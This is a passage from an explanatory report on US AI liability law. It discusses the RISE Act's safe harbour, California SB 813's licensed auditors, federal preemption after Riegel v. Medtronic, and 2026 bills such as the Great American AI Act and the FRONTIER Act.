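One part of the bill's definition of an error covers false, misleading or incomplete outputs and actions that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Oddly, a developer relying on that part would have to argue that the harm was foreseeable, and then that going ahead wasn't reckless. The bill also protects developers against claims by people other than the professional's client. If a licensed engineer used an agent to set a factory's alarms and the building next door burned down, the neighbour might lose their claim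 against the developer because of a bargain they had no part in.

AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists no co-sponsors and no action after its introduction in June 2025. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

Under the May 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would license private organisations to audit developers and certify that they had reduced serious risks. A certified developer would gain a defence against suits over personal injury and property damage. Certification might do more for alignment than a published document, because an inspector can examine the model before it hurts anyone. Developers could also learn in advance what counts as enough care.

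The weakness is that developers would choose and pay their inspectors, who could win business by being lenient. The attorney general could revoke a lenient inspector's licence, but Haykel doubts that the office would have the technical knowledge to spot one. An audit could also be out of date within weeks. The bill was still pending when Haykel analysed it in August 2025. California's two-year legislative session has since ended, so if the bill hadn't passed by then, it would have to be reintroduced.

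Haykel describes two narrower bargains. A state could cap a certified developer's damages, which would preserve the incentive to prevent small accidents but weaken the incentive to prevent large ones. Or it could protect the developer only from claims by its own customers. The second seems clearly better because the factory, as a customer, can negotiate a lower price in return for giving up its right to sue, or buy another agent, while the neighbour has neither option.

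### Federal override of state law

Most tort law is state law, so Congress could end much of a developer's liability by overriding it, which lawyers call preemption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device blocked his state-law claims. A federal statute barred states from adding different "requirements", and the Court treated a duty enforced through damages as a requirement.

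The wording of an AI bill could therefore determine whether people can sue over harm caused by AI. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years. A Senate Commerce Committee document warned that courts treat "regulating" as including common law and product liability, so the ban would also have blocked suits over deaths. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The bills of 2026 were drafted more carefully on this point. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years it would override state laws on the development of AI models, but Trahan's office says it would preserve common-law remedies, "including product liability claims". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument for a national rule, which is that "risks created by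 AI don't stop at state lines" and that the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all 50.

ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) replies that states would keep control only over how companies use AI, while the core safety work happens during development. (ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that Haykel wrote for.) This limit could affect liability too, because a state statute making developers strictly liable, like the Rhode Island bill, might count as a law on development, though a judge could still hear an ordinary negligence suit over an agent's training.

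In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risks, having outsiders audit that work, and reporting safety incidents. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, so the neighbour's negligence and product claims should survive. A strict liability statute would probably survive too, because it falls outside the three areas.

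Some of Ramakrishnan's proposals for making ignorance expensive might be preempted. A state law that increased a developer's damages because it had failed to disclose an incident or hire outside evaluators would come very close to the areas where states are forbidden to regulate. Developers would argue that the law imposed a new obligation, and the state would reply that it only changed how much a developer owed after losing a lawsuit. After *Riegel*, the developers would have the better argument, at least for catastrophic risks.

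In return, the federal government would gain the power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one that a developer used only internally. Developers that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. For the largest harms, this power would be more useful than a state's right to award damages that nobody could pay. It would not address smaller harms such as a factory fire, which would still be left to ordinary lawsuits. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the override and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers to report violations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, where it was still pending in September.

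Senators have been working on their own versions. A March draft called the Trump America AI Act would create a duty of care and make developers liable for foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but the National Law Review reports that it expressly preserves common law. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating the separate Senate draft that would make companies responsible for safe design. That draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The bill's effect on tort claims would depend on whether the final wording preserves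 common law and whether injured people, or only the government, could sue a developer that breached the new duty.
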